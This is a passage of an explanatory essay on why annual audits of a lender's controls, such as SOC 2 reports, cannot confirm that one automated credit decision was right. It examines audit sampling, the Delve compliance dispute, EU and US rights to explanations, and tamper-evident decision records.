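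Their ideas about timing are more directly useful to the applicant. They warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so findings should lapse automatically when their assumptions stop being true. Between audits, they want automated monitoring of things that change quickly, including "configuration drift", where a system's settings depart from the intended ones. This monitoring could have detected that the lender's server had missed an update. It would have provided evidence about the server on the afternoon in question, though not about her application. The paper's many co-authors include employees of AIUC and of organisations that evaluate AI models, who might gain work from its recommendations.

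An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, likens such auditors, who investigate safety protocols and legal compliance, to financial accounting firms. On that description, the audits examine the organisation, as do the yearly audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

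On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on AI safety, which Duball also calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Under the main terms quoted by Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company is to adopt "robust internal controls" and work with an "independent external auditor" who assesses whether those controls are effective. A board committee then evaluates the auditors' reports. The audit covers the organisation's controls, much as in the ANS report, although these controls are meant to deal with the risks of AI models.

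*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. No date is set for finishing the audits. The order is odd because the auditors may start work before the standards exist. The standards are also internal to each company, whereas a SOC 2 auditor measures controls against criteria that the AICPA wrote.

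Desai objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both honour it with assessments of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A-LIGN's opinion on ANS is limited, yet a reader can find out which criteria A-LIGN used, what it tested and what it left out. The accord's published terms don't guarantee outsiders this information.

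## Why a report on controls does not settle a single decision

By answering a complaint with its auditor's report, the lender relied on an argument like this:

1. Our controls worked during the year.
2. When our controls work, we make our decisions properly.
3. So we made the decision on application 4417 properly.

The auditor's opinion covers line 1, in all material respects. No auditor has signed line 2, which comes from the lender or from a reader who assumes it. Line 3 would follow if lines 1 and 2 held without exception, but reasonable assurance allows for exceptions. The lender can therefore make only the more sensible claim that it probably made the decision properly, and the strength of that claim depends partly on how much the auditor examined.

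### How many items an auditor tests

Auditors seldom examine everything. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling in audits of financial statements, an auditor who tests a control looks for deviations, meaning cases where someone didn't carry out the control as prescribed. A model change without a manager's approval would be one. Three things determine the size of the sample:

- the tolerable rate, which is the highest rate of deviations the auditor would accept without relying less on the control
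- the rate of deviations the auditor expects to find
- the risk the auditor will accept of rating the control too highly

The PCAOB suggests a tolerable deviation rate of 5 per cent or less if the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control and has no other tests of it. With other evidence, 10 per cent or more may be reasonable. An auditor who expects some deviations needs a larger sample to show that the true rate is still below the tolerable one.

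Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed sampling experts at the Big 4 accounting firms and two other international firms. Audit teams typically planned for no deviations. The firms that gave figures mostly used tolerable deviation rates of 5 to 10 per cent and confidence levels of 90 to 95 per cent, which lead to samples of 22 to 59 items. The survey is old and concerns financial audits, but the same statistical method applies to a SOC 2 report. A-LIGN's test of the ANS handbook control sampled 25 employees, which is within that range.

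In the PCAOB's own example, an auditor tests 60 items, finds no deviations and may conclude that the true rate probably doesn't exceed 5 per cent. The calculation behind this is short. If a share *p* of all items deviate, the chance that 60 random items are all clean is

(1 − *p*)^60.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of a clean sample of 60 is (1 − *p*)^60. At *p* = 5 per cent this is 4.6 per cent, so a clean sample would be unlikely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate consistent with a clean sample at 95 per cent confidence, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 per cent.

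Suppose the 60 items were credit decisions, chosen at random from the lender's 1,000,000. If the sample contained no errors, up to about 48,700 of the million could still be faulty. With 22 items and 90 per cent confidence, the figure is about 99,400. These are upper limits, and the PCAOB treats the error rate in the sample, here zero, as the best estimate. The lender may have made no mistakes all year, but the sample can't establish that.

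The chance that the auditor looked at application 4417 is 60 in 1,000,000, or 0.006 per cent. A sample of about 3,000 clean decisions would lower the ceiling to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 decisions, but the chance that the auditor had seen hers would still be only 0.3 per cent.

The same formula gives the chance that 60 random decisions include at least one faulty one:

| Faulty decisions in the year | Share of the total | Chance that the sample includes one |
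|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10% | 99.8% |
| 50,000 | 5% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 45% |
| 1,350 (one afternoon) | 0.135% | 8% |
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.006% |

If every server ran last year's model on the afternoon of 12 March, the auditor would very probably miss it. Even if the auditor found one of that afternoon's decisions, the opinion might not change. Two firms told Christensen and colleagues that a team that finds a deviation can double the sample and still judge the control effective if it finds no more. An expert at another firm said its teams usually don't do this, because they expect the larger sample to contain more deviations.

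The arithmetic also depends on random selection. Five of the six firms let auditors pick items haphazardly, without a random method, and only one of those five said it requires a larger sample when they do.

There is also a problem with "probably" that doesn't depend on the auditor. The applicant complained, so her case isn't a random draw from the million decisions. Suppose 1 per cent of decisions are faulty, and a tenth of the people affected complain, compared with one in 200 of everyone else. The lender then gets 1,000 complaints about faulty decisions and 4,950 about sound ones, so about one complaint in six is justified, although 99 per cent of decisions are sound.

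These figures are hypothetical, but whenever people affected by faulty decisions complain more often than others, faulty decisions make up a larger share of complaints than of all decisions.

### What the auditor samples

So far the sample has consisted of credit decisions, which can make the audit look more relevant to the applicant than it is. Auditors often sample instances of a control instead, such as approvals of model changes or quarterly reviews of who has access to a server. Suppose the lender changed its models 40 times in the year and the auditor inspected 25 of the change tickets. That is good evidence about approvals, since it covers more than half of them. But the auditor has examined no credit decisions, so the chance that the applicant's decision was tested falls from 0.006 per cent to zero.

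Auditors may test automated controls without taking a sample. Christensen and colleagues found that firms sample these less often than manual controls, presumably because a program that works once should work the same way next time. An auditor might enter one test application with a score of 9 per cent and confirm that the software refuses it. One test is reasonable evidence for a fixed threshold on a single machine, but weaker evidence if the lender has 30 servers and one of them missed an update.

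The list the auditor samples from matters too. The PCAOB warns that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. An auditor looking for bills a company left out of its books should start from later payments, where the missing bills will show up. Likewise, to find a model an engineer loaded without a change ticket, the auditor has to start from the servers or the decisions.

### A control can work while the decision is wrong

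In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described audit as the "control of control". Large organisations are too complex for outsiders to inspect directly, so auditors check the organisation's own systems of checking. Power worried that organisations then focus on being auditable, and that audits reassure people without anyone establishing how well the underlying work is going. For example, an auditor can easily check that a manager signed off on a model change, but it is much harder to check whether she understood it, which matters more to the applicant.

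A decision can be right or wrong whether or not the lender followed its controls. The PCAOB gives the example of a payment that shows no sign of the required approval but may still be proper. It expects only some deviations from controls to produce errors. So even if the lender had skipped its controls in 48,700 cases, far fewer decisions might have been wrong.

Errors can also arise when nobody deviates from a control. The manager may read every page of the test results and still approve a faulty model. Or the lender's controls over model changes and access may both work, but it may have no control that would catch the credit bureau sending the income of someone else with the applicant's name. Testing more items doesn't help. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every transaction and still miss a material error, because the procedure was the wrong one or the auditor didn't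 recognise the error in a document.

Financial auditors don't assume that working controls make the accounts right. The PCAOB's standard includes a simple model of the risk that a material error survives the whole audit:

AR = IR × CR × AP × TD.

AR is the risk the auditor will accept. IR is the chance that a material error arises if there are no controls, and CR is the chance that the controls miss it. AP is the chance that the auditor's broader checks, such as comparing this year's figures with last year's, miss it. TD is the chance that direct tests of transactions miss it.

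Suppose AR is 5 per cent and IR is 100 per cent. If the controls catch nine material errors in ten, CR is 10 per cent, and if the auditor does no broader checks, AP is 100 per cent. TD is then 0.05 / (1 × 0.1 × 1) = 50 per cent, so the auditor can test transactions lightly but still has to test them. The PCAOB offers this as a planning aid, not an exact formula. Even so, it shows that auditors of accounts treat good controls as a reason to do less direct testing, while the lender treats them as a reason to do none. A SOC 2 opinion covers the controls and does not include direct testing of the transactions.

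Accountants use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what the public expects from an audit and what auditors believe they have promised. The usual example is fraud, which many people assume an audit will catch. The profession has often replied that the public needs educating, but Power was sceptical because he thought it unclear even to insiders what audits achieve. In the applicant's case, however, the auditor seems less to blame than the lender. A-LIGN warns readers plainly in its report on ANS that controls can fail. A lender that sends such a report in reply to a question about one refusal invites the applicant to misread it.

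### The system changes during the year

An annual opinion covers the lender's system as a whole, but the lender may run many versions of it in a year. If it replaces the model every month, a sample of 60 decisions includes about five from each version. Finding no faults in five decisions rules out, at 95 per cent confidence, only a fault rate above 45 per cent for that version. The annual figure of 4.9 per cent is therefore very weak evidence about the March model, unless the versions are so similar that evidence about one applies to the others.

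The control may also miss some changes. A lender that uses a language model gives it written instructions, which an employee can easily reword. A procedure that requires approval for a new "model" may not cover that change. The data can also change without any action by the lender. For example, a credit bureau might start sending 0 instead of a blank for people with no credit history, and the unchanged model would then process their applications as if they had a score of zero. Some language models also give different outputs for the same input, so a test on Tuesday may not show what the model did on Monday.

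The AICPA is updating its criteria with such systems in mind. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points on model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and if the AICPA approves the criteria, they will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027. The new criteria should lead more auditors to ask whether a lender controls its prompts, but auditors would still be assessing controls rather than individual decisions.

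### Readers can't recheck the auditor's evidence

The tickets an auditor inspects and the auditor's working papers stay private, so the reader of a SOC 2 report has to trust that the auditor did the tests. A dispute over a company called Delve shows how much depends on that trust.

Delve, an American startup founded in 2023, sells software to help companies get through SOC 2 and similar audits. In March 2026 an anonymous group of customers called DeepDelver accused Delve of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and passing them to accounting firms that signed without real checking (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The group relied on a leaked spreadsheet that led to 494 SOC 2 reports, and press accounts described 493 as nearly identical.

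That number is weaker evidence than it seems. It counts the files that contain a particular stock sentence about security software, including some unfinished drafts and a few test entries. Companies often use templates to describe their systems, so shared sentences in those descriptions don't prove much.

The auditors' part of the reports is more troubling. DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports. Each one stated, with the same word missing, that the auditor couldn't test the response to security incidents because there had been none. Each also stated that no customer had left during the period, which is hard to believe of so many companies. Some drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions although the client hadn't yet described its system. If that is accurate, somebody wrote the conclusions before an auditor could have had grounds for them.

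Delve denies the accusations. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, alleges that an attacker became a customer under false pretences and stole company data, and that the posts mix fabricated claims with material taken out of context. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* quotes the company as saying that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. But Kaushik admits that Delve "fell short" of its own standards. He says it is removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free new audits and halting any automation that interacts with audit work. The last measure suggests that Delve's software had some part in the audits, though not that it wrote the conclusions.

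Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, has since cut ties with it. Analytics Drift's *Delve Removed from Y Combinator After Fake Compliance Scandal Rocks AI Startup* reports that Delve's co-founder confirmed the split on 4 April, and Hills adds that Y Combinator's chief executive cited a breakdown of trust. WeMoral, which sells software for whistleblowers, also reports a class action filed in California on 21 April. Neither the split nor the lawsuit shows that the reports were false. On 21 May, Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) described the allegations as unproven.

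The AICPA has acted on the general problem without naming Delve. Accounting firms in its peer review programme have other accountants check their work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards. Reviewers often can't detect this from one file, so the guidance suggests that they compare several engagements, often about five, if they see signs of trouble. The AICPA also planned, from 1 June, to contact review teams early in the process. Its concern predates the scandal, since its materials for reviewers include an article from 1 February on promises of "fast and easy" SOC reports.

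DeepDelver found the pattern by comparing reports, which is a sensible remedy, but the loan applicant can't do the same. She has only one report, and a copied report can look as convincing as an original. Peer review doesn't help her much either. Firms undergo it once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and Secureframe's *AICPA Peer Review* notes that they can choose to keep the results out of the public file.

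Business customers have somewhat better options. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to get written confirmation that the auditors designed and carried out their own tests, and to compare the report's conclusions with how their own security works in practice. The applicant can't make that comparison because she knows nothing about how the lender's servers operate.

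### What audits of controls do well

Such audits are still useful. They assess an organisation's controls, and in some respects they do this well, but they don't show whether the decision about a particular applicant was right.

Auditors sample mainly because checking everything costs too much. If an expert needs half an hour to recheck a credit decision, checking all 1,000,000 would take 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 people working full time for a year. Checking a sample of 60 would take 30 hours. The PCAOB weighs the cost of examining everything against the harm from a wrong conclusion, and so accepts some uncertainty. But this reasoning supports sampling only when the question is about all the decisions, because rechecking application 4417 alone would take half an hour.

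Confidentiality is a good reason to use an auditor. An accountant bound to secrecy can inspect files that the lender couldn't show to all its applicants. An applicant benefits from this if she trusts the accountant, but the accountant can answer a question about her own application only by looking at her file.

Audits also deter misconduct. An employee who knows that an auditor may inspect any ticket has a reason to fill in all of them. This probably works better against routine carelessness than against deliberate shortcuts, since a clerk who skips the second signature on 100 refusals has only a 0.6 per cent chance that a random sample of 60 will include one of them. Deterrence does nothing about faults that nobody knows of, such as a missed update. Auditors also have reason to be careful, because regulators can end their business. The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the audit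 firm BF Borgers with fraud, and companies that had used the firm then had to find another accountant for their filings (Winston & Strawn, *SEC Charges Audit Firm BF Borgers with Fraud*). Such penalties come after other people have relied on the reports.

The best argument for these audits is that they find large faults. A sample of 60 would almost certainly expose an error affecting a tenth of the lender's decisions, and fixing it could help 100,000 people, most of whom would never have complained. Checking complaints one by one might miss the common cause. A regulator with limited time should probably put finding such errors ahead of checking application 4417.

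Auditors can also test transactions directly. In a financial audit, they might compare a sample of recorded sales with the invoices and use any errors to estimate the total error. In the PCAOB's example, auditors find $3,000 of overstatements in a sample of 50 items out of 1,000, and so project a total of $60,000. Auditors can use the same sample to test both controls and transactions, so they could check that a manager signed off a refusal and then recalculate the score. This deals with the objection that a control can work while the output is wrong, at least for the decisions in the sample.

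Under the PCAOB's rules, auditors should examine an item individually if they can't justify accepting any sampling risk for it, typically because an error in it could be large enough to matter by itself. An auditor could likewise examine every disputed decision. The lender or a regulator would have to ask for this, because one loan is too small relative to the lender's accounts to qualify under the usual idea of materiality.

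The strongest reply to the applicant's objection is that auditors can now use software to check every decision instead of a sample. The PCAOB's standard dates from 1983, when examining all the data usually meant paying people to read it. Today an auditor can load all 1,000,000 decision records and have a program list every case where the lender refused an applicant with a score below 8 per cent, or where the version label doesn't match the approved model. This removes sampling risk and gives the auditor a result for every application, including 4417.

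The test still depends on the records. If a server logged the version it was supposed to load instead of the one it loaded, the test would not detect the missed update, however many decisions it covered. It would also not detect another applicant's 9.1 per cent stored under the applicant's name. A SOC 2 report normally gives one result for each control, so the applicant wouldn't learn what the program found in her case unless the lender or the auditor agreed to give her that line of the output.

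## Legal rights to have one decision explained or reviewed

The applicant can sometimes get information about a refusal without the lender's agreement. She has a legal right to the data behind an automated refusal and an explanation of it in the European Union, and to the main reasons for it in the United States. These rights cover her own application, not the lender's controls. But the lender writes the answer itself, so she also needs a way to check whether it is true.

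### A refusal over €10 a month

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

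The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as meaningful in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case much like the applicant's. A mobile phone operator in Austria relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet when it refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company went to court, claiming trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting", and the court found that she couldn't understand from this how it had arrived at her score. The company supplied nothing more, but the city authorities responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that it had done enough, so CK had to sue again.

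There was another oddity. The score that Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed very good credit, yet the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing her second case saw clear signs that the company's information was false. It appointed an expert, who said that CK needed at least:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth and address
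- the mathematical formula
- the value she received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value (all ages from 30 to 39, say)

With these, CK could have redone the calculation herself. The expert also wanted the company to hand over a list of scores produced by the same formula in the six months before and after CK's. A company could invent a formula that gives one customer's score, but it would struggle to invent one that also fits a year of other people's scores.

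The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the result in their own case. Even if the process is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for CK to understand which of her data it used. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, our lender could tell the applicant that with €300 more income a month, her estimated chance of default would have been 7.8 per cent and it would have accepted her.

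The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to check that the explanation is accurate, since otherwise any company could send incorrect information and the right would be useless. The Court did not say that she must. Under the ruling, a false explanation breaks the law because it doesn't describe what the company actually did. CK can also see her data to make sure they are correct. If the phone operator received a different profile from the one she was sent, she is entitled to that profile and to an explanation of the difference.

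The expert's package is easy to check, but most people would find it hard to read. The applicant would need the model to check the simpler sentence about €300.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the lender may argue that it doesn't apply if an employee confirms each refusal. That argument has been weaker since 2023, when the Court held in *SCHUFA Holding* that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business receiving the score draws strongly on it. The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, which were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026.

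### Letting a judge look instead

The Court of Justice of the European Union's answer on trade secrets is more promising for anyone who wants to verify a decision. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data if that access would reveal a business secret. The Court ruled out such blanket exclusions. A company that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the claimant may see.

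Confidential inspection of this kind is a way to check one output without opening the system to the person who complains, and it needs no new technology. Suppose the authority takes up application 4417. It could:

1. obtain the weights in use on 12 March, the features, the threshold and the log
2. have an expert run the weights on the features and see whether the score is 9.1 per cent
3. compare the features with the applicant's payslips and the credit bureau's file
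4. change the income by €300 and see whether the lender's explanation holds

It could then tell her, without showing her any of the model's weights, that the explanation is accurate or that the income on her file belongs to somebody else.

The Court did not describe the procedure in these terms. Under its ruling, the judge looks at the files to decide what the claimant may see, whereas the Vienna court had also asked whether a judge could verify the company's information independently. Still, the GDPR gives data protection authorities access to all the information they need for their tasks and binds their staff to secrecy, so an authority has the power to run such a test.

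The applicant has to trust the authority, its expert and the files. She may reasonably object that she can't argue with evidence she isn't allowed to see, and that her own expert might notice something the authority's expert missed. EU rules on trade secret lawsuits offer a compromise, and the Vienna court looked to them as a model. Under these rules, a court may restrict access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. Applied to the loan, this would let someone acting for the applicant question the lender's account without making the scoring formula public.

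Inspection is also slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the ruling in Luxembourg, after which the case went back to Vienna. Hardly anyone would go through that for a €10 phone contract, or even for a loan. An authority can move faster and choose cases that seem to share a cause, but an applicant can't count on their case being chosen.

And there must be something to inspect, which there won't be if the lender has deleted the March model and its features.

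### The AI Act's duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment. The Act calls the developer of a system its "provider" and the organisation using it the "deployer". Our lender is therefore a deployer, and also a provider if it built the model itself.

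High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the legal purposes of these records, which are to spot risks and substantial changes to the system, support the developer's monitoring after sale, and help the deployer monitor how the system runs. The purposes don't include settling a dispute about one person's case, although a log kept for monitoring might well help.

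The Act specifies little about what the log must contain. *Article 12 Record Keeping* lists minimum contents, such as the time of each use and the input data that led to a match, but only for systems under point 1(a) of the annex, which identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric traits. There is no such list for credit scoring. A lender might record the time and the score but not the features, including the income that the model received, and argue that this is enough to monitor the system.

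Both the developer and the deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. For a decision on 12 March, the minimum period ends in September, which covers the applicant's complaint in June but would not have helped CK. Regulated banks instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires, so the period depends on that law.

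None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices.

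Some lenders may have even longer. If a type of system is lawfully on the market or in use before the new date, the same regulation lets it continue without additional obligations until its design changes significantly. It is unclear whether retraining a credit model on fresh data every month counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a lender could run a model introduced in November 2027 for years without having to meet the Act's logging duties.

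### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the Act gives people a further right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system, except systems for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision (*Article 86*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

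Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If an employee weighs the score alongside other documents and refuses the loan, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 still could. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so the GDPR comes first. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that the new right may therefore have limited practical effect.

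BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, is more hopeful. It argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case also applies to Article 86. It says an explanation should tell people enough to recognise a breach of the Act, such as a lack of human oversight, so that they could complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. BEUC also wants companies to explain such decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons if they refuse to explain one.

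These are proposals for official guidelines, and they rely heavily on a letter written by the organisation that may have broken the rules. A lender is unlikely to admit that its employee approves refusals without reading them. A complaint to the authority is probably the more important half of BEUC's plan, because the authority can demand documents.

Article 86's start date is unclear. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* delays the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies and the right should already be in force. But it covers only "high-risk" systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the delayed sections, so a lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until December 2027. The applicant could reply that Annex III already names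 credit scoring and that lawmakers who wanted to delay Article 86 would have listed it among the delayed provisions. Her reading fits the timetable's text better, but the text doesn't settle the point.

In *'YETTEL BULGARIA' EAD v FB* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025), a Bulgarian court asks whether Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a phone customer find out how a company generated automated invoices. In *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, Smith (2026) identifies this and one other case as the first to reach the Court on the Act's substantive rules. Writing in May, before the Act's general application date, he thought that neither could yet succeed on Article 86 and that both had problems besides timing. Phone bills are also an odd test of the article, since billing doesn't obviously fit any use listed in Annex III.

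### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have required American lenders to explain refusals of credit for decades. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the requirement that a lender refusing an application either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them within 60 days. Under the text quoted in BankersOnline's *Reg B Adverse Action*, the lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal policies.

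The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, interprets it in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually scored or considered. It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the connection with creditworthiness looks strange. But it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. The CFPB also thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

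A lender can choose among several methods of picking the reasons, and they can give different answers. The CFPB describes two. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the biggest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, the other the average for all applicants. Suppose a simple scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 83:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
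|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 19 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 84 | 99 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in length of residence (8 points) when she is compared with people who just passed, but in income (15 points) when she is compared with everyone. Two lenders with identical models could therefore refuse her for the same score, list different reasons first in their letters, and both comply with the law. Even an honest list of reasons partly depends on how the lender chooses to summarise the calculation, and she can't work out her score from it.

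If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an employee then refuses her, the reasons she is given must come from what the employee reviewed. This rule helps to separate the model's part in the decision from the employee's. In the earlier example, a clerk refused an applicant with a score of 7.1 per cent without the required second signature. A letter that gave a scored factor as the reason would break the rule, but the applicant wouldn't know that unless she also learned her score and the threshold.

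She has a better chance of finding out if the lender used someone else's data. A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to tell her if it relied on outside information such as a credit report, and to disclose any credit score it used and the key factors behind that score. She can then get the report from the credit bureau and dispute any errors. The report is useful evidence because it comes from the bureau, not the lender.

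The duty to give reasons still applies after a period of deregulation. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on how the duty applies to complex algorithms (listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*), but the regulation and the official interpretation remain. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* describes a rule in force since 21 July 2026, whose three main changes do not affect the notice of reasons.

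One of the three still limits what an applicant can do with the reasons she is given. The rule removes the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking policy could count as discrimination because of its unequal effects. Suppose her letter cites "length of employment", which can stand in for gender, and she can show that this factor disadvantages women more than men. Under Regulation B, that unequal effect is no longer enough to make the policy unlawful.

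### Audits and single cases in one law

The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, requires both explanations of individual moderation decisions and audits of the largest platforms. Under Article 37, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the platform meets its obligations under the Act, including the obligation to explain its moderation decisions. Under the EU's 2026 amendments, AI Act checks on AI systems built into such platforms start from these audits and the platforms' own risk assessments and safeguards.

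Other articles deal with single decisions. If a platform removes a user's post or suspends her account, Article 17 requires it to give her a statement of reasons. The statement must include the facts the platform relied on, the law or house rule it applied, and whether it used automation to find the post or make the decision. Article 24 requires online platforms to send these statements, without personal data, to a public database run by the European Commission. The user can complain to the platform, which mustn't leave the complaint to software alone. Article 21 also lets her take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, which normally has 90 days to decide. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform, but the platform has to engage in good faith and pays the fees if it loses.

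As with the lender's report, a clean audit doesn't settle a dispute about one post, and a dispute body could restore the post without learning anything about the rest of the system.

The public database falls between the two. Researchers can use it to count how often a platform says it relied on automation. But each entry is the platform's own account, and the database doesn't include the post itself, so nobody can check from the database alone whether the reasons were true.

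Platforms and dispute bodies must also report the number and outcomes of the disputes they handled. Disputes, like complaints to the lender, aren't a random sample, so the share of disputed decisions that are overturned isn't the error rate for all moderation. A high share would still be a good reason to have the review, since those users would otherwise have been left with the wrong decision.

A similar body would find it harder to review loan refusals. A reviewer who has the post and the platform's rules can decide the case afresh without knowing which model flagged it. That tests whether the decision was right without verifying the computation. A credit reviewer could correct an income figure or notice a missing signature, but nobody can tell just from reading a loan application that the chance of default is 9.1 per cent. To check that score, she would need the model, and so the kind of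 access that a court or an authority has.

### What an explanation supports

The applicant may now have a letter of reasons, a copy of her data and perhaps a sentence about an extra €300 of income. The lender wrote the letter and holds the logs behind it. An authority that inspects the files can establish more, as a comparison across the seven claims shows:

| Claim | The lender's explanation and data | Confidential inspection |
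|---|---|---|
| 1. The record is unaltered | No support | Only where someone else holds a copy, such as the credit bureau |
| 2. The record is complete | No support | Little; the lender may never have logged a second score, or may have deleted it |
| 3. The inputs were true | Some; she can spot errors in data she knows | Good, where outside evidence exists |
| 4. The lender used the approved model | No support | Fair, if the approved weights reproduce the score |
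| 5. The output follows from the model and inputs | No support | Good, if the lender kept the weights and features |
| 6. The lender followed its stated rules | Little, though it may reveal a breach | Fair; signatures and thresholds are easy to check, careful review is not |
| 7. The decision was right and fair | Gives her grounds to argue | A court can rule on whether it was lawful |

The explanation is most useful for checking claim 3, but even there she sees only the data that the lender chose to send. A copy of her original form will look correct even if the software misread it.

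It is easier to use an explanation to show that a decision was bad than to show that it was good. CK received a score that didn't fit her refusal, and the contradiction persuaded a court that something was wrong. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a low score and a plausible reason, she would have had much less basis for a challenge, whether or not they were true. A computer-generated explanation may also misdescribe the model unintentionally, and cryptographers have proposed proofs to address this problem.

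The legal duty to be accurate gives the lender a reason to tell the truth, and a stronger one if an authority might inspect its files. But the inspection relies on the lender's own records. An employee who changes a log entry beforehand can mislead the authority as easily as the applicant, unless the lender kept the log in a form that lets outsiders detect the change.

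## Signed records and tamper-evident logs

An ordinary log is weak evidence because the lender that keeps it can rewrite it, and also runs the backups and access rules that should prevent this. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, points out that the central logging services many companies use have the same problem, since a dishonest operator can silently alter or omit entries and outsiders cannot independently check. The lender can address this by giving other people something early on that it can't later take back.

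### A receipt on the day

The simplest version is a signed receipt. On 12 March the lender sends the applicant a signed copy of the record of its decision with the refusal letter. If the lender's log later shows a different score, she has a document signed by the lender that contradicts it.

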